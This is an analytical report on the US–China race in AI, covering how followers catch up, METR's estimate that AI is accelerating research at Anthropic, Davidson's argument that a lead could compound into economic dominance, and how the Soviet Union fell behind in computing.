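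Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks toward zero on any measure with an upper limit, as long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Under some technical conditions, the gap on a measure without a limit shrinks toward zero only if the measure grows more slowly than the already extremely slow log log C, where C is compute.

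A follower's model can close the gap with the leader's on one measure while falling further behind on another. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of the steps in a task and the follower's on 0.2 per cent. On a 100-step task, they succeed about 90 and 82 per cent of the time. If both become ten times more reliable, they succeed about 99 and 98 per cent of the time, and few customers would pay much extra for the better one. But the longest task each can finish half the time grows from about 700 steps to 7,000 for the leader and from about 350 to 3,500 for the follower, so the gap in task length grows tenfold.

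A middle power that wants AI to process tax forms is in the first situation and can expect to get what it needs, while one that wants agents to run a year-long research project is in the second. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls can maintain a lasting gap in abilities of the second kind but only delay a rival's progress in the first. They add that even gaps that eventually close tend to widen at first and may last a long time.

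Catching up also depends on what a follower can buy. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) derives a guarantee that a trailing developer will catch up if extra investment in each input keeps improving its model by at least some minimum amount. A follower may still catch up without meeting this condition, but a country that can hire more researchers and can't get chips for their experiments has no such guarantee.

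### Methods that work best at large scale

All these arguments are less favourable to followers if new methods help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

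They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolate that at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale they use for 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. The Chinchilla rule cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct.

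The study extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

If the result holds, it puts China at much less of a disadvantage than a university or a small state. A rough interpolation between the small and large experiments suggests that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a little over half of the saving, while one with a millionth would get very little. Both big improvements were also public, so any country with enough chips could use them.

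Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 to estimate how far scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, depended on compute, on methods that all developers share, and on each developer's private methods. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance. They conclude that developers without access to growing amounts of compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

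Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Private and shared methods contributed about equally to that drop. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, but DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers it was compared with.

Since then, compute per training run has become a less reliable guide to which models are at the frontier, as Kaplan's statement about Claude suggests. GPT-5, for example, scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with an estimated one-eighth of the training compute. Mertens and colleagues' data don't cover compute used for experiments.

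### An illustrative estimate of the lag

Some simple arithmetic shows why a large gap in compute can produce a lag of only months. It is an illustration and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Suppose two countries use the same methods and devote the same share of their compute to training. The leader has R times as much compute. Each year, algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by a, and new chips multiply it by c. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown R-fold:

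(a × c)^lag = R, so lag = ln(R) / ln(a × c).

Take a = 6, from Ho and colleagues, and c = 2.5, the yearly growth since 2024 in the compute of newly sold chips according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. America's share of world compute is 72 per cent and China's is about 10 per cent, so R is 7.2 and the lag is

ln(7.2) / ln(15) = 0.73 years, or about 9 months.

For a country with 1 per cent of world compute, R is 72 and the lag is about 19 months. Other plausible values give quite different answers.

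| Yearly algorithmic progress (a) | Yearly growth in compute (c) | Lag with 10% of world compute | Lag with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 1 (no progress) | 2.5 | 26 months | 56 months |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12 months | 25 months |
| 20 | 2.5 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 5 | 7 months | 15 months |

The last row uses the growth of compute in frontier training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold a year since 2020.

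Because the formula takes the logarithm of R, having a tenth of the compute adds only about ten months to the lag. The lag also stays constant as long as both countries' compute grows at the same rate. A follower can therefore remain in second place for years.

The estimate of 9 months for China is slightly longer than the average of 7 months that Epoch AI observed from 2023 to 2025. This agreement suggests the reasoning is plausible but tests it only weakly, because the uncertainty in *a* alone allows anything from 5 to 26 months. There is hardly any data to compare with the estimate for a country with 1 per cent. Mistral's estimated lags are shorter than 19 months, but a French company can train on chips in other countries.

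The formula leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Who uses the chips.** Epoch AI notes that the leading American laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute, so national shares may misstate the gap between the developers themselves. Anthropic's elevenfold advantage over Z.ai in spending on research and training compute, for example, would give a lag of about 11 months.
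- **Rented and smuggled chips.** If these doubled the compute available to Chinese developers, the lag would fall from 9 months to 6.
- **Unequal growth.** If China's compute only doubled each year while America's grew 2.5-fold, the lag would grow by about a month a year. If China's methods also improved fourfold a year instead of sixfold, because the best ones need more compute or stay secret, it would grow by nearly three.
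- **Copying.** Distillation and downloaded weights let a follower skip some of the work, which may be why the observed lag is shorter than 9 months.
- **Skill and intent.** The formula gives every country with 1 per cent of world compute a model 19 months behind the frontier. A country without an experienced team, or one that uses its chips for something else, won't have such a model at all.

### What could close the channels

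Companies could keep their methods secret for longer. If American methods took six months to reach Chinese developers, the formula's lag would rise from 9 months to about 13. Fogelson and colleagues argue that secrecy slows followers, but that they still eventually converge with the leader on measures with an upper limit, unless shared progress stops altogether. Secrecy is also hard to maintain while employees can change jobs. Stricter employment contracts or security rules would help, but might make it harder to recruit.

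A company can protect a model more completely by not releasing it. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and they may not know what it can do. In May 2026, for instance, Google DeepMind announced an "AI co-mathematician" that Epoch AI lists as unreleased. But an unreleased model earns no revenue from customers to pay for more chips.

A company can make distillation harder while still selling access to its model. It can hide the model's detailed reasoning, check who its customers are, and limit or block accounts that seem to be collecting training data. These measures make copying more expensive, but a company with millions of customers will have trouble telling copiers from heavy users. If the barriers worked, Chinese developers would have to do more of their own experiments, where their shortage of chips limits them most.

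The greater risk for third countries is that Chinese companies could stop publishing the weights of their best models. Some already keep strong models closed. In April 2026 Alibaba, which built its reputation on open models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. Meta, once the main American advocate of open weights, did the same with Muse Spark that month. Chinese developers will probably be more tempted to close their models as they look for more revenue.

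An end to open-weight releases would have little direct effect on China's lag behind the United States, although smaller Chinese developers would lose models they now learn from. The effect on a middle power would be much larger. With open weights, it can have a model about four months behind the frontier without training anything. If it had to train its own on 1 per cent of the world's compute, the illustrative lag would be 19 months. A model it had already downloaded, if four months behind at the last release, would be 16 months behind a year later.

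## Whether a lead in AI grows by itself

The last section's estimate of China's lag depends on the assumption that training methods improve equally fast in the US and China. According to the dominance doctrine, described in the first section, this will stop being true once AI systems do most AI research, and a lead of a few months will then grow until the two-power race ends.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

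Recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, could widen a lead. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and both make their methods six times as efficient each year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The American company's methods are then 6^0.5 ≈ 2.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If its AI then becomes good enough to speed up its progress tenfold, the American company makes five years' worth of progress at the old rate in the six months the Chinese company needs to reach the same point. Its methods are then 6^5 ≈ 7,800 times as efficient as its rival's.

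The lag in this example is still six months. If American progress then hit a limit, a Chinese company with the same speed-up would reach that limit about half a year later, and the race would be close again. A lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to gain something its rival can't win back, such as most of the world's industry.

### How much AI speeds up research today

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

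Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

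METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers.

Researchers must become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if only methods speed up, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. (The last section's figures, sixfold yearly growth for methods and fivefold for compute, give 2.9.) Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of AI's contribution is uncertain. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally,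 progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the group's forecasts had hardly moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by then. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a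 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027 for the AI researcher. A straight-line projection of recent progress gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in its parameters. The trend in staff's own reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. All three methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent.

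None of this shows that the gap between the United States and China is growing. Lifland and colleagues assume in one version of their model that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. A Chinese developer six months behind Anthropic might be getting about that much help now, compared with Anthropic's 1.7. The difference in capability would then be widening even if the lag stayed at six months. Britain's AI Security Institute found no increase in the Chinese lag in hacking ability this autumn, but a few months is too short to settle the matter.

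### Limited compute and slow experiments

METR does not think faster growth in training compute explains Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to research compute, the chips that run experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more of these chips so that they don't sit waiting for results. Tadepalli uses a model in which

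software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

By this estimate, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra chips are counted. Under the formula, a shortage of chips would also weaken the loop, because ten times the labour with the same research compute gives only 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times the progress.

If a Chinese developer had AI researchers as good and as numerous as an American rival's, but only a seventh of the research compute, the American company would progress about 2.4 times as fast by Tadepalli's formula. The actual gap would be larger because running AI researchers also takes chips, though copying would offset some of it. Limited compute therefore slows the loop for everyone but favours the country with the most chips. A middle power with 1 per cent of the world's compute would benefit from the loop even less than China.

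Some experiments are also slow. A month-long training run delays the next decision by a month, however quickly the researchers think. AI may also lack the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds rapid but uneven progress in public models' research skills. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model to code by automatically checking whether its code works, but they may need months to learn whether a research direction was good.

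These limits may not last long. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. The strength of this finding is hard to judge because so much of the evidence remains secret.

The leader could also lose its advantage or give it up. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the weights. American companies might also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on shared limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports such shared measures because he thinks developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If only American companies slowed down,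 Chinese companies would have time to catch up.

### From a lead in AI to a lead in output

Even a very large lead in AI would not necessarily make one state dominant. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether such a lead could make a state dominant through economic growth alone.

Economies now grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at a rate g, each one's output after t years is

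Y(t) = Y₀e^(gt),

and the ratio between them never changes. Davidson thinks this would end once AI and robots could do nearly all mental and physical work. A country can't buy more people with its output today, but it could then build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and so more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

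A simple version makes the growth rate proportional to size, so that it equals kY. Output is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

The table applies both equations to an invented world of two economies that start at 60 and 40 and don't trade with or copy each other. Under steady growth, both grow at 3 per cent a year. Under accelerating growth, the larger starts at 3 per cent and the smaller at 2 per cent.

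| Year | Steady growth: leader | Follower | Leader's share | Accelerating growth: leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 81 | 54 | 60% | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 108 | 72 | 60% | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 146 | 97 | 60% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 159 | 106 | 60% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's output becomes infinite a few months after year 33, so a real economy would have to leave this path before then. The follower stays about 17 years behind throughout, but the difference in output becomes enormous.

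Davidson makes the same point with a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At 3 per cent annual growth, the rival would take 14 years to reach the leader's current size. If the leader keeps that 14-year lead until both economies are doubling every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, and its economy will be 128 times as large. Growth has to become about that fast for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output.

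### Davidson's objections to his own argument

When countries trade with one another, their growth is more like that of a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks AI could give the United States that much. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the US share to about 73 per cent. The same rise would bring China's share to two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain started at about 1 per cent and took four centuries. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

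No country makes everything it needs, either. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to learn to build ASML's lithography machines. Davidson suggests that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and it would soon recover the loss if economies were doubling every year or faster. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually.

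He finds the diffusion objection the most convincing. Followers can copy discoveries through the channels described in the last section, and companies in the leading country would speed this up by selling their technology abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could, for example, earn a great deal by showing a German manufacturer how to build better robots in its existing plants, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that profit its own companies, and Chinese companies might take the customers.

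Countries might also fear the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can keep it united.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that a group of democracies would extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. That bloc would then be the single dominant power in AI, and a middle power's position would depend on whether the bloc admitted it.

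A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed the resources of space before others could. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output.

Physical industry limits how quickly a lead in AI could grow. Davidson considers whether one company could acquire more productive capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other assets. A company that started with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion. He estimates that doubling would take about a year when AGI first arrives, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the chance of success somewhat, because the company might have far more capable AI by the time it began to build.

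### Whether rivals could still copy the leader

In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that diffusion would be too slow to matter, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than today, a rival that took a year to copy a machine would have one that was outdated by a century of progress at today's pace. The commenter also expected automated research to reduce leaks and spying, since few or no people would know the important secrets and the leader could stop its AI systems from passing them on.

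Davidson replied that rivals would have AI too and could use it to copy faster. He also thinks most technology spreads because companies sell and publish it. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model helped others reproduce it. The commenter accepted that countries with comparable AI could keep up but didn't expect rivals to have it in time. If progress were that fast, a Chinese system six months behind might be of little use for reverse engineering.

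Davidson and the commenter also disagreed about what sales abroad would achieve. Davidson pointed out that the German government could tax robots built in Germany, and that a supplier such as ASML could wait a few months and work with the second-placed AI company instead. The commenter compared the German factories to the railways and mines that Europeans built in their colonies, which gave the colonies little power. The commenter also expected the leader to keep its best technology for itself and find ways around any uncooperative supplier.

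The effect on the two-power race depends largely on whether China stays close enough to use and sell competitive AI during the fastest period of progress. If it does, Germany can buy from either side and the leader will struggle to contain its discoveries. Otherwise, the leader could decide how much AI everyone else gets.

Nuclear weapons pose another obstacle. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate North Korea. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but thinks a large enough technological lead might eventually let the leading country disable a rival's nuclear forces.

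### The White House's comparison with the Industrial Revolution

In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, asked whether AI would separate rich countries from poor ones as the Industrial Revolution did in what historians call the Great Divergence. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* repeated the comparison in April.

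The advisers show that the United States is far ahead in investment. American companies attracted more than $470 billion of private AI investment between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion for companies in the European Union. In the first half of 2025, AI investment added 1.3 per cent to American GDP at an annual rate. But these figures measure only what the United States has put into AI. The advisers also use them to support the administration's policy of "American AI dominance".

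The forecasts the paper collects don't show that a lead grows by itself. Most predict that AI will raise the level of GDP by between 1 and 45 per cent, often over ten years. If the United States gained the full 45 per cent and every other country gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent, well short of the half that Davidson's argument requires. The paper cites one estimate of explosive growth, 45 per cent a year, for AI that can do every human task. It otherwise excludes AGI, and so the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

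The historical comparison also provides little evidence about competition between leading powers. The paper argues that AI could greatly increase the GDP of "countries that embrace it", as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), but a country can embrace AI without developing it. The first Great Divergence separated a group of industrial countries from the rest of the world. Britain, where industrialisation began, produced only about 8 per cent of world output in 1900.

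## How the Soviet Union fell behind in computing

Soviet computing is a closer precedent for a two-power race in AI than the Industrial Revolution is. The Soviet Union built its first computer within about two years of the West and matched the United States in overall military power around 1970. In the mid-1980s it was still the United States' nuclear equal, but its computers were mostly five to ten years behind American ones, and it made far fewer of them.

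### A strong start

Soviet engineers began work on the MESM computer in 1948 and had it running in 1951, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). It was the first electronic computer in continental Europe to keep its program in memory, so users could change its task without rewiring it. Britain had built such a machine in 1949 and the United States in 1950. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to produce a computer in series.

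At first both superpowers used computers for scientific and engineering calculations. In the late 1950s American companies found a much larger market in offices, which needed machines to keep accounts and records. IBM and its rivals already sold typewriters, cash registers or punch-card machines to these customers and knew how to help people with no technical training. The Soviet Union had no comparable industry. Its engineers also favoured analogue computers, which represent numbers as voltages and solve equations well but handle text poorly.

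The M-20 was the most important Soviet computer of the period. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 machines over about fifteen years, counting both the M-20 and its transistor version, the M-220. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them, since it knew what the Americans were doing and could command the resources.

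The table compares dates for similar machines from Goodman and from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

| Western computer | Nearest Soviet equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| EDSAC, stored-program computer, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
| Philco S-2000, transistor computer, 1958 | M-220, 1964 | 6 years |
| IBM 1400 series, office computers, 1960 | Ural-10 series, 1965 | 5 years |
| IBM System/360, 1965 | Ryad-1, 1972 | 7 years |
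| IBM System/370, early 1970s | Ryad-2, late 1970s | 7–8 years |
| Cray-1, supercomputer, 1976 | None by November 1984 | More than 8 years |

### The decision to copy IBM

IBM's System/360 was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. An office that outgrew a small model could move to a larger one without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union's attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and badly suited to office work. Soviet factories probably made fewer than 1,000 of them in seven years, while IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

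The Soviet government decided to copy the IBM family instead, though the date is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet scientific official leaked the decision in about 1964, but the official history gives December 1969, when Moscow signed an agreement with five East European allies. Goodman describes a more gradual process, in which Moscow announced a new "Unified System" in 1967 and the allies then argued over the design. Some wanted their own designs out of national pride. East Germany was already copying IBM and wanted the others to join it, and IBM's huge stock of software strengthened its argument.

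The Unified System, usually called Ryad, involved 70 to 80 enterprises and several hundred thousand people. Its engineers used their own circuits to carry out the same instructions as IBM's machines, so that IBM software would run. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) judged that IBM's technical documents had helped them more than the IBM hardware they acquired. Compatibility varied between models. East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers could not get an IBM program to work on the Soviet ES-1020.

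Ryad took as long as IBM's original project. It was still a big improvement for Soviet users, who could now get disk storage and printers that handled ordinary text. Goodman suggested in 1979 that the Soviet bloc effectively had the second-largest computer company in the world.

### Zelenograd and the shortage of chips

Soviet designers also needed integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. In 1962 Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, two American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union and defected, proposed making the new town of Zelenograd, near Moscow, a centre for microelectronics. According to Asia Times, it became the main site of the Soviet effort to build modern electronics for the military.

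Nine years later, the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) reported that the Soviet electronics industry still could not supply enough integrated circuits for mass-produced computers. By the mid-1980s, Soviet factories made about 20 types of microprocessor, many adapted from American designs, typically four to seven years after the originals. Many Soviet chips handled only a few binary digits at a time, so engineers had to combine several to make one processor. The CIA thought they used this approach because Soviet factories had trouble making a whole processor on a single chip.

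Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. This made it harder for Soviet factories to improve, because they lacked the huge production runs that American manufacturers relied on to discover which steps ruined the most chips.

Foreign-built factories did not easily solve the Soviets' production problems. A Japanese company built them a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation, and handed it over in December 1976. The company itself stopped making that type of memory the same year. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

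### Missing the personal computer

The Soviet Union made almost no personal computers until the mid-1980s, according to *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), a CIA report on a conference of American experts. The Soviet Agat, modelled on Apple's computers, cost up to 3,000 roubles, while Western machines cost hundreds of dollars. Mikhail Gorbachev's government planned to produce 1.1 million personal computers by 1990. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) puts Soviet production in 1987 at 51,000. American companies made 8.7 million that year.

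The table's figures for earlier years come from the 1971 CIA memorandum and *Soviet Union*, a late-1970s Time article.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers made, 1955–69 | 90,000 | 5,200 | 17 to 1 |
| Computers made, 1970 | 16,000 | 800 | 20 to 1 |
| Computers installed, late 1970s | 300,000 | 22,000 | 14 to 1 |
| Personal computers made, 1987 | 8,668,000 | 51,000 | 170 to 1 |

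The ratios don't all measure the same thing, but they suggest that the Soviet Union roughly held its distant second place while computers were large machines for institutions, then fell much further behind when computers became a consumer product. Soviet officials had a political reason to hesitate because they feared that widespread computers would weaken the state's control of information.

### How analysts measured the lag

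The CIA usually estimated the Soviet lag by comparing when the two countries first delivered civilian products that did the same job. Its 1985 estimates varied widely between technologies.

| Technology | Soviet lag in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (large office computers) | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
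| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

The tape figure is the age of the American product that matched the Soviet bloc's best in 1984, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Comparing first deliveries also understates the lag of a country that can build a prototype but can't make many good ones. Allowing for quantity, quality and cost added about four years to the mainframe lag. The CIA assumed that civilian machines were a fair guide to military ones, which it had less opportunity to examine.

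Estimates from other years are similar. The CIA put the lag on general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s. A US assessment from the late 1970s, published by the National Security Archive, called the computers the Soviet Union was introducing in industry and the armed forces "roughly 10 years behind". The experts at the November 1986 conference agreed on five to ten years or more. These estimates are not entirely independent, since Goodman was one of those experts.

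The Soviet lag, measured in years, grew quickly in the 1960s and then changed fairly little. In 1980 the CIA forecast that it would grow again, and that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s. But measured by first deliveries, Ryad-2 lagged by about as many years as Ryad-1 had. The difference in what the two countries could do with computers still grew, because seven years of progress meant much more in 1985 than in 1965.

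### Testing the explanations

The Soviet Union fell behind partly because it copied American computers. Its planners waited to see which American system succeeded, and its engineers then took at least as long to reproduce it as the Americans had taken to develop it. A country that does this will always be at least one product generation behind. But the policy doesn't explain why Soviet copying was so slow, since Japanese companies also built computers that ran IBM software, and Goodman considers them the most successful at it.

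The way the state rewarded factory managers partly explains why Soviet computing fell behind. A computer plant's main target might be the number of processors it built. Disks, tape drives and printers counted for less, and customer service for very little. A manager who did too well could expect a higher target the next year, and one who introduced a new model risked missing the current target. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. One institute in Uzbekistan used its computing equipment for three hours a day instead of the official norm of fifteen, and its main computer kept overheating in a room without air conditioning.

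This account fits the fact that Soviet tape and disk drives were further behind than Soviet processors. However, the CIA's 1971 memorandum attributed the poor quality of this equipment to the long neglect of precision mechanics, which had also left Soviet typewriters among the most outdated in the world. Both causes probably contributed.

Ministries also duplicated one another's work. While the Ministry of the Radio Industry was preparing Ryad, the instruments ministry, Minpribor, was designing its own computers to use IBM's instruction set. Later the electronics ministry, which supplied Minpribor's chips, decided to make competing minicomputers. American companies duplicated work too, but their customers could leave weaker suppliers, whereas a Soviet enterprise had to accept the supplier that planners assigned.

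The lack of a civilian market was probably the main reason the Soviet Union fell behind. By Time's figures, three-quarters of American computers were in commercial use. Military uses accounted for only about 7 per cent of Western-made integrated circuits by value and 3 per cent by number. American companies could therefore spread the cost of new technology over millions of civilian sales, while Soviet industry mainly served the armed forces, scientific institutes and state enterprises. Soviet production runs were smaller as a result, as the CIA's estimate of microprocessor output shows. The lack of private buyers also explains why the ratio of American to Soviet output rose so sharply with the personal computer.

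Western export controls made matters worse. The United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on what they would not sell to communist states. In 1971 the CIA reported that CoCom and separate American rules had so far denied the Soviet Union the equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits. In 1977 Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer, as Time reported. Moscow responded with a campaign to get such technology by other means, which the CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) called "massive" and well organised.

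The controls could not stop software from reaching the Soviet Union. IBM had thousands of customers and published much of its documentation. Several East European states had also bought System/360s legally and could join IBM's main user group. Goodman thought a serious attempt to withhold the software would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

Eastern Europe's experience also suggests that CoCom did not cause the whole lag. Its countries faced Western controls too, yet Goodman thought some of them might have been ahead of the Soviet Union for their size. He suggested that greater contact with Western specialists was one of the main reasons. The Soviet government restricted its citizens' travel and made little use of the legal contacts it had.

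Brooks and Wohlforth emphasise a different kind of isolation. From the late 1970s, new technology became so expensive and risky to develop that Western and Japanese companies increasingly shared the work and spread production across countries. One study they cite found that companies in information technology and biotechnology formed an average of 6.5 new alliances a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. Over 90 per cent of alliances in the 1980s were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union had to make nearly all its key components within its own bloc.

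This can't explain the original lag, which was already about seven years when Ryad appeared in 1972. Brooks and Wohlforth use it to explain why a long-standing lag became so much more damaging in the 1980s, and why Moscow responded by opening its economy instead of just spending more. In 1987 it legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s.

### Why missiles were different

The Soviet Union kept up in nuclear weapons and missiles because it could concentrate its resources on them. It worked hardest on both in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fastest relative to its rivals' economies. The programmes needed fairly few computers, and the armed forces, unlike ordinary users, could refuse bad equipment. A US assessment published by the National Security Archive inferred from Soviet successes in missiles and space that the available computers had been good enough.

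Engineers could also make up for unreliable parts. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers each, while America's Minuteman and MX carried one. Suppose each computer fails on 5 per cent of flights, independently of the others, and the missile needs any two to work. The chance of losing at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

Individual Soviet computers failed in flight tests, but as of 1985 the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the onboard computers failed as a group. A state can afford to install three computers for every one it needs on its missiles, but not in every office and factory.

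Military parity with the United States was expensive. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. Brooks and Wohlforth also cite Gorbachev's recollection that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the state spent on science went to military research and development.

The Soviet lag in electronics began to matter militarily around 1980, as weapons came to depend more on computers. Computers and software made up less than 2 per cent of the development cost of the F-4, the main American fighter of the 1960s, but over 26 per cent for the later F-15 and more than 40 per cent for the F-18. A 1983 intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, found Soviet military technology about five years behind overall but up to fifteen years behind in some areas of computing.

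The evidence that poor computers actually harmed Soviet weapons is weaker. In 1985 the CIA found few cases where computers were holding back a particular weapon, perhaps because Soviet designers avoided projects that needed good computers. It thought the damage was greatest in missile defence and in the systems that commanders use to follow and direct a battle.

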